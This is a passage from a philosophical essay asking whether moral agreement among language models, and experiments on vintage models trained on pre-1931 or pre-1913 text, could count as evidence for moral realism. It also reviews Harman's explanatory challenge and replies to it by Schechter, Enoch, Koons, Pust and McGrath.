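With *r* = 0.77, three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, and no number of models would count as more than 1.3. With *r* = 0.2, three people count as about 2.1.

Agreement between better models isn't necessarily stronger evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%.

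The researchers could identify these shared mistakes because they had an answer key. We have no answer key for moral questions, so we might mistake an error that all the models share for the discovery of a moral fact.

The models may still be right about cruelty. They are right about protons, but a thousand models that agree about protons add almost no evidence beyond the physicists' measurements. Similarly, if agreement about cruelty is evidence of moral facts, most of that evidence comes from the people who wrote about cruelty, many of whom had seen or suffered it. Agreement between models mainly shows that a moral representation isn't an accident of one network's random starting weights.

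### How far models agree about morality

There is little direct evidence about the third premise, that moral representations are among those that converge. Reblitz-Richardson studied models from a single family. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* covers three families, but calculates each model's directions from the same labelled scenarios. Finding such a direction in every model shows that each can distinguish the labelled groups, but not that the models organize moral concepts in the same way.

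Two studies tested whether what they found in one model transfers to another. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) reports that directions for concepts including harmfulness and honesty carry over after a linear transformation, such as rotating and stretching the space. This result favours the realist most, though harmful acts aren't always wrong. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, trained probes to detect which of five ethical theories, such as Kant's or utilitarianism, a step of a model's reasoning drew on. The probes worked best at layer 63 of 81 in a Llama model but at layer 17 of 81 in a Qwen model of similar size. Probes moved from one model to the other lost between a third and a half of their performance. So the models shared some of what the probes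 used, but much of it was specific to each model.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five leading models on 100 scenarios, and all five gave the same verdict on 79 of them. Most of the other 21 were cases that philosophers also dispute, such as pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, torturing a prisoner to find a bomb, and editing the genes of embryos. Models therefore tend to agree and disagree where people do, as we would expect if they learned their verdicts from people. Agreement between separately trained models on questions that still divide the people they learned from would be more surprising, and better evidence for the realist.

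The same study offers a hint of this, because the models agreed more on the disputed scenarios when they reasoned before answering. But the researchers chose those scenarios because the models had disagreed about them when answering immediately, so agreement would probably have risen somewhat on any second attempt. Models might also reason their way to the same answer because they learned the same arguments.

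Agreement is lower on everyday conflicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. On average, any two of the four models tested gave the same verdict 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, ranged from 0.32 to 0.62 across the pairs. In a similar experiment, *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that a GPT model cleared the person asking in 79% to 85% of dilemmas, while Claude did so in about 55% and Gemini in about 51%. These models presumably learned from much of the same text, so the gap may come from how their developers trained them afterwards.

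Even when models agree, they may be converging on the outlook of particular people. In *The Convergent Ethics of AI?*, Coleman, Neuman and colleagues (2025) found that six leading models all gave priority to care and fairness and put less weight on authority, loyalty and sanctity. A realist could say that the models agree because care and fairness really do matter more. But political liberals tend to have the same priorities, so a critic can explain the result just as easily by who wrote the training text and who rated the models' answers.

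Models and people can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that three leading models each matched the majority verdict of human annotators 88% to 89% of the time, but that the models and the annotators differed in the moral considerations they gave. If an act's wrongness explained why they all condemned it, we might expect them to cite the same features as making it wrong. Shared verdicts are therefore weak evidence of shared moral representations, and the third premise remains largely untested.

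### Natural abstractions

The realist can improve the argument by using the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed. An abstraction here is a summary that leaves out most of a thing's details but keeps what matters for predicting its effects elsewhere. An astronomer predicting a planet's motion can treat its star as a single point with a certain mass, because the positions of the star's atoms make almost no difference at that distance. An abstraction is natural if a wide variety of minds and machines would arrive at it, given suitable experience. People who had never seen snow would probably have no concept of it, but they would soon form one if they moved somewhere snowy.

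This hypothesis would explain convergence without appealing to copying. If the world makes certain summaries useful, networks should learn them even from different sources.

Wentworth distinguishes the things people value from human values themselves. He once put the probability at about 70%, and later at no less than 85%, that the hypothesis is true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He is less sure that human values are a natural abstraction, mainly because values can differ so much between cultures. A visitor from a distant culture might recognize pain, friendship and a broken promise but disagree about when a promise may be broken.

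If only the things people value are natural abstractions, networks would converge on pain, fear and betrayal, which Harman can already use to explain the passer-by's reaction. Sturgeon's case would be stronger if goodness or wrongness were itself a natural abstraction.

Such a discovery would help him considerably. Critics doubt that wrong acts have anything in common that explains their effects, or that moral properties add anything to the underlying natural facts. A natural abstraction of wrongness would be a single summary of many different acts, from which people could predict effects such as resentment, lost trust or revolt without knowing the details of each act. It would also make "wrong" less like "dragon", because it would summarize patterns in what people do to one another, not just in stories.

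But researchers who found such an abstraction would still have to show that it was wrongness. It might instead be social disapproval, which is probably a natural abstraction too, since it predicts gossip, punishment and exile. The history of slavery might help to tell the two apart. If slave societies that fully approved of slavery still suffered the effects the abstraction predicted, that would be evidence that the abstraction was wrongness, though a critic could attribute the effects to the slaves' suffering and resentment.

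Even agreement with aliens would not settle whether there are moral facts. Suppose that beings on another planet, with no human text to learn from, also had rules against killing companions and breaking promises. They might have these rules because groups without them fall apart. A reductive naturalist could identify rightness with whatever allows groups to live together, and Harman could accept moral facts of that kind because they depend on the aims of the agents concerned. An error theorist would reply that the aliens had discovered which rules are useful, and that neither they nor we have any reason to think breaking them is wrong.

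## What changing the training data could show

Separately trained models agree partly because they learned from much the same text, so an obvious next step is to change the text. Developers can train a model again from the same random starting weights on a different collection of text and ask it the same questions. Nobody could run a similar experiment on the passer-by by raising her again in a family that admired cruelty and comparing her two reactions.

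An experiment that changes the training data measures P(R | *d*), the probability that a model forms some moral representation given a body of training data. Harman and Sturgeon disagree about P(*d* | M), which concerns why people wrote what they did. But the experiment can still show whether a moral representation depends on writers' verdicts, on their arguments, or only on their descriptions of what people did and what happened next.

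A data-only explanation holds that the text accounts for the model's verdicts and that moral facts had no part in producing the text. Its simplest version, on which the model just copies its sources, makes an exact prediction. Suppose a share *q* of the writers who discuss slavery in some kind of passage condemn it, and the model gives condemnation a probability *p*. Its average penalty is:

−[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)]

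This is lowest where *q*/*p* = (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which means *p* = *q*. If 5% of the writers condemned slavery, a model that had only learned to predict text should condemn it in about 5% of its answers. A rate of 60% would need further explanation, and a realist might offer a moral one. But the rate also depends on the prompt. If a question is phrased like a Quaker sermon, the model should answer more like writers who used that style, and they condemned slavery more often.

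### Models trained on old text

Asking a current model to answer as people would have in 1800 is a poor substitute for retraining, because its training data includes later writing. Models have trouble distinguishing even recent periods. *ChronoCulture* (2026) compared six models' predictions with surveys from 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. The models could often predict a country's attitudes at one time, but they could not reliably predict how those attitudes changed. For example, Canadian attitudes to abortion shifted markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama-3.3-70B predicted similar answers for both years.

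Several groups have therefore trained models only on old text. Owain Evans calls these models "vintage" and proposed, in *Vintage Large Language Models*, using them to test forecasting and scientific invention. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest they know of in *Introducing talkie*. They trained talkie, which has 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, and trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture on text from the web. Comparing the two models' moral judgments would come close to the ideal experiment, since the training text is the main difference between them.

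The closest available comparison uses a different modern model. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) studied whether talking to Talkie changes people's view of the past, and as part of this they compared its moral verdicts with GPT-5.5's. They rewrote twelve old survey questions as unfinished sentences without moral vocabulary, on subjects such as contraception, spanking, and a married woman taking a job when her husband can support her. Each model completed each sentence 25 times. The two models gave opposite verdicts on ten of the twelve. Talkie's answer on interracial marriage was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

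The models differ less about morality in general than the figure of ten out of twelve suggests. Yakura and colleagues chose contested subjects and asked nothing about slavery. They took four of the questions from a list of those on which American opinion had changed most. GPT-5.5 also avoided taking a side in 94 of its first 300 answers, so the researchers had to make it choose.

Even so, the data-only explanation predicts roughly this result, and many realists would too. An essay in The Philosopher describes "Dogmatic Realism", on which slavery was always wrong although many people failed to realise it. A model that learns from mistaken people will probably repeat their mistakes.

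According to a reader's comment on the blog post *Value learning for moral essentialists*, realists expect an AI's values to converge whatever it learns from, while anti-realists expect the data to matter a great deal. Talkie's answers count against this bolder realist prediction. The comment adds that a realist is likely to reply that the model needed more data or less biased data. That reply is fair only if the realist says beforehand what the bias is and how the answers would change without it, because otherwise no result could count against her view.

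Talkie's training text has biases that a realist could name. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a historian asked 70 copies of the model for their profession, age and home. The speakers they described were overwhelmingly male and often lived in London, with professions such as physician, journalist and "Gentleman". A realist could predict that adding letters and diaries by women would change the model's judgment about married women's work, but the data-only explanation leads to the same prediction, because those texts would contain the women's own opinions.

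Models can also reproduce prejudice from their training text without any bias in who wrote about what. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When researchers gave two of them the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller one produced the stock figure of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographic study and made up its statistics. Given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the larger model wrote a birth notice. These are single samples from small models, but they fit the copying account well.

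### Keeping later opinions out

An experiment on old text depends on keeping later text out. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection for anachronisms, yet Talkie can still reproduce some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. They mention modern introductions and footnotes in old books as one way later facts can get in. Later moral opinions could get in the same way, since a modern editor of a planter's memoirs is likely to comment on slavery.

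Training a model to hold conversations is a second way that modern views can enter it. Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and similar books for this training, but then had one current Claude model grade Talkie's answers and another hold practice conversations with it. They accept that this makes Talkie's behaviour less true to its period. If the conversational version of Talkie condemned something its sources accepted, Claude's influence would be an obvious possible explanation. Yakura and colleagues say that the historical model in their verdict test had no instruction tuning, which makes its answers better evidence.

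Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter. They trained a model with 7.24 billion weights on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. In the examples they used to teach it to answer questions, every word of an answer had to appear in a passage from the period, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this". They then measured the probability the model gave to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. It gave lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1913, while a modern Llama model's probabilities changed little across the centuries.

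Excluding modern norms also matters because harmlessness training can shape a model's moral answers. The post *token and taboo* points out that current models learn to be harmless by current standards, and that in America in 1850 it was taboo to say there was nothing wrong with interracial relationships. A developer in 1850 who trained a model to be harmless by the standards of the time would have trained it not to say this, though it is the answer a realist hopes to find.

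### Whether a model trained on old text would condemn slavery

*Value learning for moral essentialists* suggests that an AI might learn the intuitions and dispositions that lead people to make moral judgments, rather than just a list of rules. The post says such an AI might become an abolitionist if sent back to the 1700s. We could test this by training a vintage model on text whose authors nearly all accepted slavery and seeing whether it condemns slavery anyway.

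The existing English models aren't suitable. Most of Luo and colleagues' training text dates from 1800 to 1900, and Talkie's runs to the end of 1930. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and the United States abolished slavery in 1865, which means much of this text comes from people who opposed slavery or grew up after it had ended. A proper test would need a cutoff of about 1700. But the historian who tested Talkie could get little from it in the English of that period, probably because so little text survives.

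A model trained on so little text might also be too weak for a negative result to mean much. When Levine and colleagues gave their vintage models examples of computer programs and asked for new ones, all the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. If such a model accepted slavery, that might be because it couldn't follow arguments against slavery.

A positive result would be more interesting. Suppose developers removed every attack on slavery they knew of, so that about 1% of the remaining passages on the subject condemned it. Suppose the model still condemned slavery in most of its answers and gave reasons, such as that slaves suffered and had not agreed to serve.

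A realist could then argue that slavery's badness helped turn the model against slavery, as Sturgeon suggested it did with people. The model had no sympathy for slaves and nothing to gain from abolition. Training had pushed it towards the verdicts of the people who wrote its training texts, and no rater had rewarded it for sounding enlightened. Yet it reached the conclusion that most of the world reached over the next two centuries. Even slavery's defenders had described whippings, escapes and revolts, and on the realist's account the model picked out from these descriptions the features that made slavery wrong.

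The realist's case would be stronger still if the model's moral judgments did not just match whatever people came to believe next. Many educated people in the early twentieth century supported eugenics, including the forced sterilisation of people they considered unfit. If a model trained on text up to 1880 produced judgments against both colonial forced labour and eugenics, those judgments would be closer to opinion today than to opinion in 1910. For the same reason, a correct forecast that slavery would end is not enough, because a model could predict abolition from the price of sugar without producing the judgment that slavery is wrong.

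The main rival reading is that the model applied principles already in its training text. In 1688, four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery that appealed to the rule of treating others as we want them to treat us. That rule is in the Gospels, which nearly every English author of the time knew. A model that had learned the rule, and had learned that slaves are people who suffer, could conclude that slavery is wrong. Consistency would explain the result, and a model that started from Aristotle's belief that some people are slaves by nature might defend slavery just as consistently.

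Some of Yakura and colleagues' participants noticed that Talkie endorsed equality in the abstract but not in its judgments about particular groups. So a model can learn a principle and still fail to apply it in cases where the people who wrote its training text also failed to. If a better model did apply the principle in those cases, the realist could ask why so many societies had it. People may accept the golden rule because it is true, or because groups that follow it hold together, so we would still need to explain why people wrote what they did.

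The model might also have learned dissenting views. Pock and colleagues describe a society's shared concepts as perpetually in conflict with themselves, and developers can't remove one side of a conflict just by deleting the texts that argue for it, because the other side's replies also contain those arguments. Aristotle, for example, reports the view that slavery is unjust and rests only on convention before he argues against it.

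### Tracing a verdict to documents

To find out whether a model had learned from dissenters, researchers could try to trace its answer to particular documents. The influence of a document *z* on an answer is the difference it makes to the answer's probability:

influence(*z*) = log p(answer | trained with *z*) − log p(answer | trained without *z*)

Training the model again without each document in turn would cost far too much. A standard approximation uses quantities that researchers can estimate from the finished model:

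influence(*z*) ≈ constant × *g*(answer) · *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

Here *g*(answer) is the direction of weight change that makes the answer more probable, and *g*(*z*) is the corresponding direction for the document. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the training penalty rises as the weights move away from their current values. A document has a large positive influence if learning to predict it moves the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more probable. The approximation is rough for large networks, whose training usually stops before the penalty reaches its minimum.

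If the answer "Slavery is wrong" depended mostly on three Quaker pamphlets that the filter had missed, that would support the dissent reading. If it depended on sermons about the golden rule, that would support the reading on which the model extended a principle. If it depended on thousands of ordinary passages about pain, captivity and escape, that would help the realist most.

A single document's influence score can mislead when several documents make the same point. If the training data contains ten copies of an argument, removing one changes almost nothing, even if the copies together have a large effect. Researchers would have to score groups of documents and then retrain the model without the most influential group. Retraining is also better evidence than a correlation between documents and features inside the model, such as the one Vetter and colleagues found for web pages about villains.

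### Text from different cultures

Agreement between models would be stronger evidence for moral facts if the models had learned from text with little in common, rather than from the same web pages. Asking one multilingual model the same question in Polish and Chinese wouldn't provide such evidence, because the same weights produce both answers. Researchers would need to train each model from scratch on a different tradition's text and remove translations, since a Polish Bible and an English one would give two models the same source.

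Some of the materials for such a comparison already exist. Besides the English and Polish models, *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model with a knowledge cutoff, which its developers intend for research on historical language. Most of the model's sources presumably show little European influence. These models differ greatly in size, so researchers would have to train matched versions before comparing their verdicts.

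A data-only explanation predicts that the models will agree where their texts agree. A moral explanation predicts this too, and adds a reason why the texts agree. That reason is hard to test for cruelty. People in Canton and Kraków felt the same pain, cared about their children and depended on their neighbours, and a critic can explain their similar condemnations of cruelty by these facts alone. Agreement between the models on questions where their texts disagree would be better evidence for the moral explanation.

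Agreement between models can also support moral claims that a realist rejects. Suppose the English, Polish and Chinese models all produced the judgment that a wife should obey her husband. A realist who counts agreement about cruelty as evidence of a moral fact would have to explain why this agreement isn't evidence of another. She could point out that men wrote most of the texts and benefited from obedient wives. That seems right, but it explains a widespread moral belief by the writers' interests. A critic will ask why the same kind of explanation doesn't work for the beliefs she accepts.

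When models from different cultures disagree, a realist will usually say that at least one is mistaken. Pock and colleagues would be more hesitant to say so. They imagine a model that sees nothing wrong with helping a friend spread fake news, and suggest that we might treat this verdict as a sign of "a socially real system of moral meaning" before we correct it. On that approach, the experiment would map different moralities but could not show that any of them was mistaken.

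### Acts and effects without verdicts

The experiment most relevant to moral explanation would remove moral judgments from the training text and keep everything else. A filter would delete sentences such as "It was a wicked thing to do" but keep "He beat the boy until he couldn't stand" and "The boy ran away that night". For comparison, the researchers would train one model on the full text and another on text with the same number of sentences deleted at random.

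Researchers could then train each model's probe on only 20 labelled acts and test it on a thousand others. If the model trained without verdicts already grouped wrong acts together, 20 examples should be enough. A data-only explanation predicts that the probe will do well on violent acts, which have obvious features in common, and badly on acts like forgery and breach of trust. A realist who thinks wrong acts have typical effects should predict that the probe will do well on all of them. This would be a risky prediction, because Sturgeon's critics doubt that wrong acts have such effects in common.

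Thick terms like "cruel" make it hard to decide what the filter should delete, but resentment is a greater difficulty. "She never forgave him" reports an effect of what he did, but people resent only what they think has wronged them, so keeping such sentences would leave moral judgments in the text. Deleting them would remove some of the effects by which realists think we can recognise wrongness, leaving only those that need no moral concept, such as flight, revenge and revolt.

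"Proton" and "witch" could serve as controls. Researchers would delete every mention of protons but keep descriptions of trails in cloud chambers, and delete every accusation of witchcraft but keep the quarrels, muttered curses and dead cows. A capable model might still group the trails that protons leave. It should not be able to pick out the women whom neighbours accused, except by traits such as poverty and a reputation for quarrelling, because the curses did not affect the cows. If the model recovered "wrong" about as well as "proton" and much better than "witch", error theorists would have to explain the difference. They could say that the model had found harm, which is real, and that people mistakenly believe harm has a further property of being wrong.

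Making the verdicts in the training data false would tell us less. If researchers replaced every condemnation of cruelty with praise, the model would almost certainly praise cruelty. But this, like steering, would override the usual cause of a verdict without showing what that cause is.

Reversing only some of the verdicts in the training data might reveal more. Researchers could reverse 25%, 50% and then 75% of the judgments about cruelty, and do the same for table manners. A model that only copied those judgments would change its answers at the same rate for both. If its answers about cruelty changed more slowly, something in the descriptions of the acts and their effects must have been supporting them. Realists and their critics would still disagree about whether this was wrongness or only suffering.

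### What no change of data can vary

All these experiments vary the text, the natural facts it describes, or both. None of them can vary basic moral truths, if there are any, while the natural facts stay the same, because moral truths supervene on natural facts.

Researchers could train a model on a million pages about imaginary cats that enjoy being on fire, and it would presumably classify setting one on fire as acceptable. Most realists would agree that setting such a cat on fire isn't wrong, so the natural facts, the moral fact and the verdict would all change together. If burning an ordinary cat for fun is wrong, researchers can't produce text from a world in which it isn't. But nobody can produce text from a world in which water isn't H2O either, so this limit doesn't count against moral facts.

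As a result, theories that disagree about the nature of wrongness often predict the same data. The table below includes response-dependence, the view that an act is wrong if suitable judges would condemn it, much as a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in good light. The table leaves out the old-text test because all six views allow that a model might either copy its authors or go beyond them.

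| View | When models from different cultures agree | What a model can learn without verdicts | Same predictions as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reductive naturalism | When their texts describe the natural property that wrongness is | That property, which a non-moral description captures | Non-reductive naturalism, unless a short description fits |
| Non-reductive naturalism | When their texts describe wrong acts and their typical effects | A grouping that no short non-moral description captures | Reductive naturalism with a long list of properties |
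| Non-naturalism | When writers knew similar base facts and had similar intuitions | The base facts only | Expressivism |
| Constructivism | When rational agents would accept the same rules | Facts about people's aims, from which it might work out the rules | Reductive naturalism about cooperation |
| Response-dependence | When suitable judges react alike | What judges react to, but not how they react | Expressivism |
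| Expressivism | When people's attitudes have similar causes | The causes of disapproval, but not disapproval itself | Response-dependence and non-naturalism |

The entries depend on further assumptions. For example, a non-naturalist who thinks reason gives people insight into moral truths may expect more agreement between cultures than an expressivist does. But however much agreement turns up, an expressivist can attribute it to human nature.

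Response-dependence and expressivism are the hardest to separate. Both predict that verdicts will follow people's reactions. They differ over whether "wrong" names a property that those reactions pick out, and probing or retraining a model could not reveal that difference.

Reductive and non-reductive naturalism are easier to tell apart. Suppose a model trained without moral verdicts did group wrong acts together. Researchers could check whether some simple non-moral measure, such as the amount of needless suffering, predicted the grouping as well as anything else did. If so, reductive naturalists would have a good candidate for what wrongness is. If every such measure failed on cases like forgery and betrayal, but the grouping still predicted who would flee, take revenge or revolt, non-reductive naturalists would have the kind of example Sturgeon's critics asked for.

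## Whether a moral claim that explains nothing can still be justified

Suppose Harman is right that the wrongness of burning the cat plays no part in explaining why the passer-by condemned it, and that the same is true of a model's verdict. It might still be reasonable to believe that burning the cat was wrong. Only Harman's epistemic premise rules this out, and many philosophers who accept his claim about explanation reject that premise.

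### How strong a premise Harman needs

One simple version is that a belief counts as knowledge only if the fact believed helps explain why the person believes it. Schechter rejects this version because someone who looks at a pot of water on a stove can know that it will boil, even though the boiling hasn't happened yet and so can't explain her belief.

This example doesn't refute Harman's own premise, which is about kinds of claims. Claims about boiling help explain many other observations, such as steam on a window. But Schechter thinks the premise needs several changes. He starts from the principle that we are justified in believing in objects of some kind only if they help explain the relevant observations. Morality mostly concerns properties and relations, such as being wrong or being better than something else, so the principle has to cover those too. It shouldn't require them to explain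 observations of themselves, since explaining anything in our evidence would be enough. And if a claim is already part of our evidence, it doesn't have to explain anything.

Schechter also allows that some beliefs may be justified without inference to the best explanation, perhaps by perception or intuition, or because everyone has to start with some beliefs. Harman, too, privileges the beliefs people start with. Schechter therefore restates the principle as one about losing justification. On his version, if we have good reason to think that the best explanation of all our evidence doesn't involve a certain property, and our evidence doesn't entail that anything has it, we lose whatever justification we had for believing that something does.

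Realists can reply to this version that the wrongness of the burning is itself part of the passer-by's evidence, so it doesn't need to explain anything. Schechter finds this reply promising, because evidence may include simple logical, mathematical and moral truths as well as reports of what people observe. But a slave trader in 1700 might have said that the permissibility of his trade was part of his evidence. A realist can answer that only truths are evidence, so the trader was mistaken about what evidence he had. This answer is consistent, but it wouldn't have helped the trader discover his mistake.

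The premise also casts doubt on parts of mathematics. Clarke-Doane points out that higher set theory doesn't seem to help explain anything we observe. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who defended mathematics by its usefulness in science, dismissed this part of it as "mathematical recreation". Anyone who thinks set theorists have good reason to believe their theorems therefore has a reason, independent of ethics, to doubt the premise.

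### Whether the premise undermines itself

The fact that a belief is justified seems to explain as little as the fact that an act is wrong. Koons (2000), in *Do Normative Facts Need to Explain?*, considers researchers who use a double-blind study because it is the best way to find out whether a drug is toxic. Harman could say that they chose it because they believed it was the best way, just as he said that the perverse children were moved by their belief that burning the cat was wrong. Koons concludes that anyone who gives up moral claims because they explain nothing must also give up claims about which beliefs are justified.

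Harman might answer that justification reduces to something natural, such as the reliability of the method that produced the belief. Koons replies that even if justification consists in being caused in the right way, causal relations don't cause anything. When a cue ball knocks another ball into a pocket, the cue ball is a cause, but the relation between the balls isn't. This reply is doubtful, because the reliability of drug trials seems to explain why drugs that pass them usually work. Koons has a stronger argument that if epistemic facts can reduce to natural ones, nothing in principle prevents moral facts from doing so too.

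Pust applies the premise to itself. It is a claim about when beliefs are justified, and its truth doesn't seem to help explain why anyone makes any judgment. So if it is true, nobody is justified in believing it. Its defenders also can't support it by saying that it seems obvious or fits our judgments about particular cases, because the premise doesn't allow intuitions to count as evidence in that way. Pust adds that Sturgeon, who seems to accept the premise, relies on supervenience, which doesn't seem to explain anyone's judgments either.

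A sceptic could reply that she doesn't believe the premise and is only showing that people who trust their intuitions contradict themselves. Pust answers that the premise isn't intuitive enough to show this, since it conflicts with many beliefs that seem at least as justified as anything we learn by observation.

The argument shows that nobody can consistently rely on the premise while claiming to be justified in doing so, though, as Pust acknowledges, it doesn't show that the premise is false. Schechter's version has the same problem if being justified explains nothing and isn't part of our evidence. A sceptic could limit the premise to moral claims, but would need a reason that doesn't apply equally to claims about evidence. Moral disagreement might be one, though philosophers disagree about evidence too.

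Elizabeth Tropman tries to dismiss Harman's demand. She argues that whether the justice of Alice's act explains Charles's belief that it was just matters only if his belief is already credible, and the credibility of moral beliefs is what is in dispute. Tilley (2020), in *Moral Explanations of Moral Beliefs*, replies that Charles's having the belief is a psychological fact, however poor the belief is. If the justice of Alice's act were part of the best explanation of that fact, we would have some reason to think that the act was just. Similarly, we don't have to assume that astronomers are right about galaxies before asking whether galaxies help explain their belief. Tilley also notes that Tropman's objection applies only if explaining a belief is enough for credibility, whereas Harman's premise is only that it is necessary. His reply seems right, so critics of the premise need another objection.

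### Whether people need moral facts for something else

David Enoch accepts that we may not need normative truths, which are truths about what people should do or believe, to explain anything. In *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* (2007), he argues that they are indispensable for deliberation. Someone deciding whether to leave her job to look after her father is trying to find out what she should do, not predict what she will do. Enoch thinks that if we can believe in numbers because we need them to explain things, we can believe in normative truths because we need them to make decisions.

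McPherson and Plunkett, in *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*, set out his argument in six steps, which in simpler terms are:

1. If a project is one that people can't rationally give up, and it requires them to trust a certain way of forming beliefs, then that way of forming beliefs provides basic justification.
2. Deliberating about what to do is such a project.
3. Deliberation requires people to trust the commitments they take on when they deliberate.
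4. So those commitments provide basic justification.
5. One of them is that there are normative truths that don't depend on anyone's psychology.
6. So people have some justification for believing in such truths.

In Enoch's sense, a project requires something if removing it would undermine people's reasons for pursuing the project at all. Scientists can't do research without sleep, but research doesn't require sleep in this sense, because sleep only makes research possible.

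McPherson and Plunkett object to the first step. They imagine Hallie, who believes against all the evidence that she sings exactly like Steve Perry of the band Journey. A demon will torture every sentient being if she stops believing it. This gives Hallie an overwhelming practical reason to keep her belief, but no evidence that it is true. The example doesn't refute Enoch directly, because deliberation doesn't require Hallie's belief. But it shows that needing a belief is different from having evidence for it, and Enoch has to explain why needing a belief to make decisions should justify it when Hallie's need doesn't justify hers.

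Schechter doubts that deliberation requires the belief. People may only need to avoid assuming that there is no answer, just as someone can search a house for her keys without believing they are there. Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, bases a similar argument on inquiry rather than deliberation, claiming that creatures like us can't inquire successfully without believing in normative facts. Inquiry aims at truth, so this version handles the case of Hallie better. But it supports norms of reasoning more directly than moral ones. A person could believe that some explanations really are better than others and still deny that burning a cat is wrong.

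Koons defends morality on the grounds that it is useful. Nobody thinks we should stop playing basketball because its rules explain no observations, he argues, since we play it for fun and exercise. He thinks the point of moral talk is to help people live together, and that talk of justified belief helps scientists agree on methods and make progress. To the objection that talk of justified belief is different because its aim is truth, he replies that if truth were all we wanted, we could calculate arithmetic tables all day. That shows that we want more than truth from our beliefs, but not that we would be content with useful falsehoods. An error theorist could agree that moral talk is useful and should continue.

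### Evidence for a claim that doesn't explain it

McGrath accepts that evidence matters but denies that a claim must explain the evidence for it. The pot of water also illustrates her point, since the lit burner is evidence that the water will boil, but the boiling doesn't explain why the burner is lit.

McGrath's moral example, as Wilkinson (2021) describes it in a review of her book *Moral Knowledge*, concerns Ted, who thinks same-sex relationships are wrong. Ted then discovers that his co-worker Fred, whom he considers a good person, is in one. He could conclude that Fred is worse than he thought, but it may be more reasonable to become less sure that such relationships are wrong. Suppose Ted was 80% sure. Suppose also that a person as good as Fred would have a 2% chance of being in such a relationship if it were wrong, and a 5% chance if it weren't. Then:

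P(wrong | Fred's relationship) = (0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.62

An ordinary observation about a co-worker has lowered Ted's confidence in a moral claim from 80% to 62%.

Wilkinson thinks this is really moral testimony, because Fred's conduct shows that he considers such relationships acceptable, and Ted defers to him. Phillips (2020), in another review of the book, finds McGrath's argument persuasive but points out that the observation bears on the moral claim only because Ted also believes that Fred is good. Physicists rely on background beliefs too, but Ted's is itself a moral belief, and a person who doubts that anyone has evidence for any moral claim won't grant it.

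The calculation also assumes that good people are less likely to do something if it is wrong. It is hard to see why they would be if wrongness has no influence on anybody.

### Why moral beliefs would be true

Philosophers call this the reliability challenge. Harman asks what reason we have to believe any moral claim, whereas philosophers who raise this challenge grant that most of our moral beliefs are true and ask how that could be anything but luck if moral facts had no part in producing them. Clarke-Doane quotes Hartry Field's remark that we should doubt a theory if its being correct would be "a huge coincidence". Schechter thinks realists may use moral claims to answer the challenge, because it calls for an explanation.

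Evolutionary debunking arguments challenge the justification of moral beliefs by appealing to their origins. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad 2024) adapts an example from Richard Joyce in which someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that she was given a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief may still be true, but she is no longer justified in holding it. Debunkers argue that natural selection resembles the pill, because it favoured moral beliefs that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those beliefs were true.

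Schechter thinks that evolution makes the argument against non-naturalism vivid but adds little to its force. The evolutionary story wouldn't be worrying if realists could explain why moral beliefs are mostly true. If they can't, they have a problem even without that story. An irrelevant cause also doesn't always discredit a belief. Boredom once led Schechter to read an article about the red-spotted newt, but that is no reason to doubt what he learned from it.

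The answer he finds most plausible is that a third factor explains both the beliefs and the facts. In a simplified version from Enoch, natural selection led our ancestors to think that actions that promoted survival were good. Since survival usually is good, many of their beliefs were true. Moral facts needn't have caused the beliefs, just as the future boiling doesn't cause anyone to expect it. But this answer assumes that survival is good, and a critic will ask why natural selection happened to favour something good.

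As Schechter reports, Clarke-Doane argues that the challenge gives us no reason to abandon our moral beliefs unless it shows that we could easily have been wrong, or that we would have believed the same things had the moral truths been different. He adds that basic moral truths couldn't have been different, and that evolution suggests our basic moral beliefs couldn't easily have been different either. Schechter objects that this argument makes it too easy to defend any belief that is hard to avoid and that, if true, is necessarily true. The defense is weaker for models, because developers could easily have trained them on other text, and Talkie's verdicts show how different the resulting moral judgments can be.

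### Learning values from people whose values are in doubt

If debunking arguments succeed, a model trained on human judgments learns from people whose moral beliefs are unjustified. Dale and Saad distinguish global arguments, which target all moral beliefs, from local ones, which target particular beliefs, such as that wrongdoers deserve to suffer or that animals matter less than people. Local arguments are more plausible and could be useful, since developers who know about a bias might correct for it.

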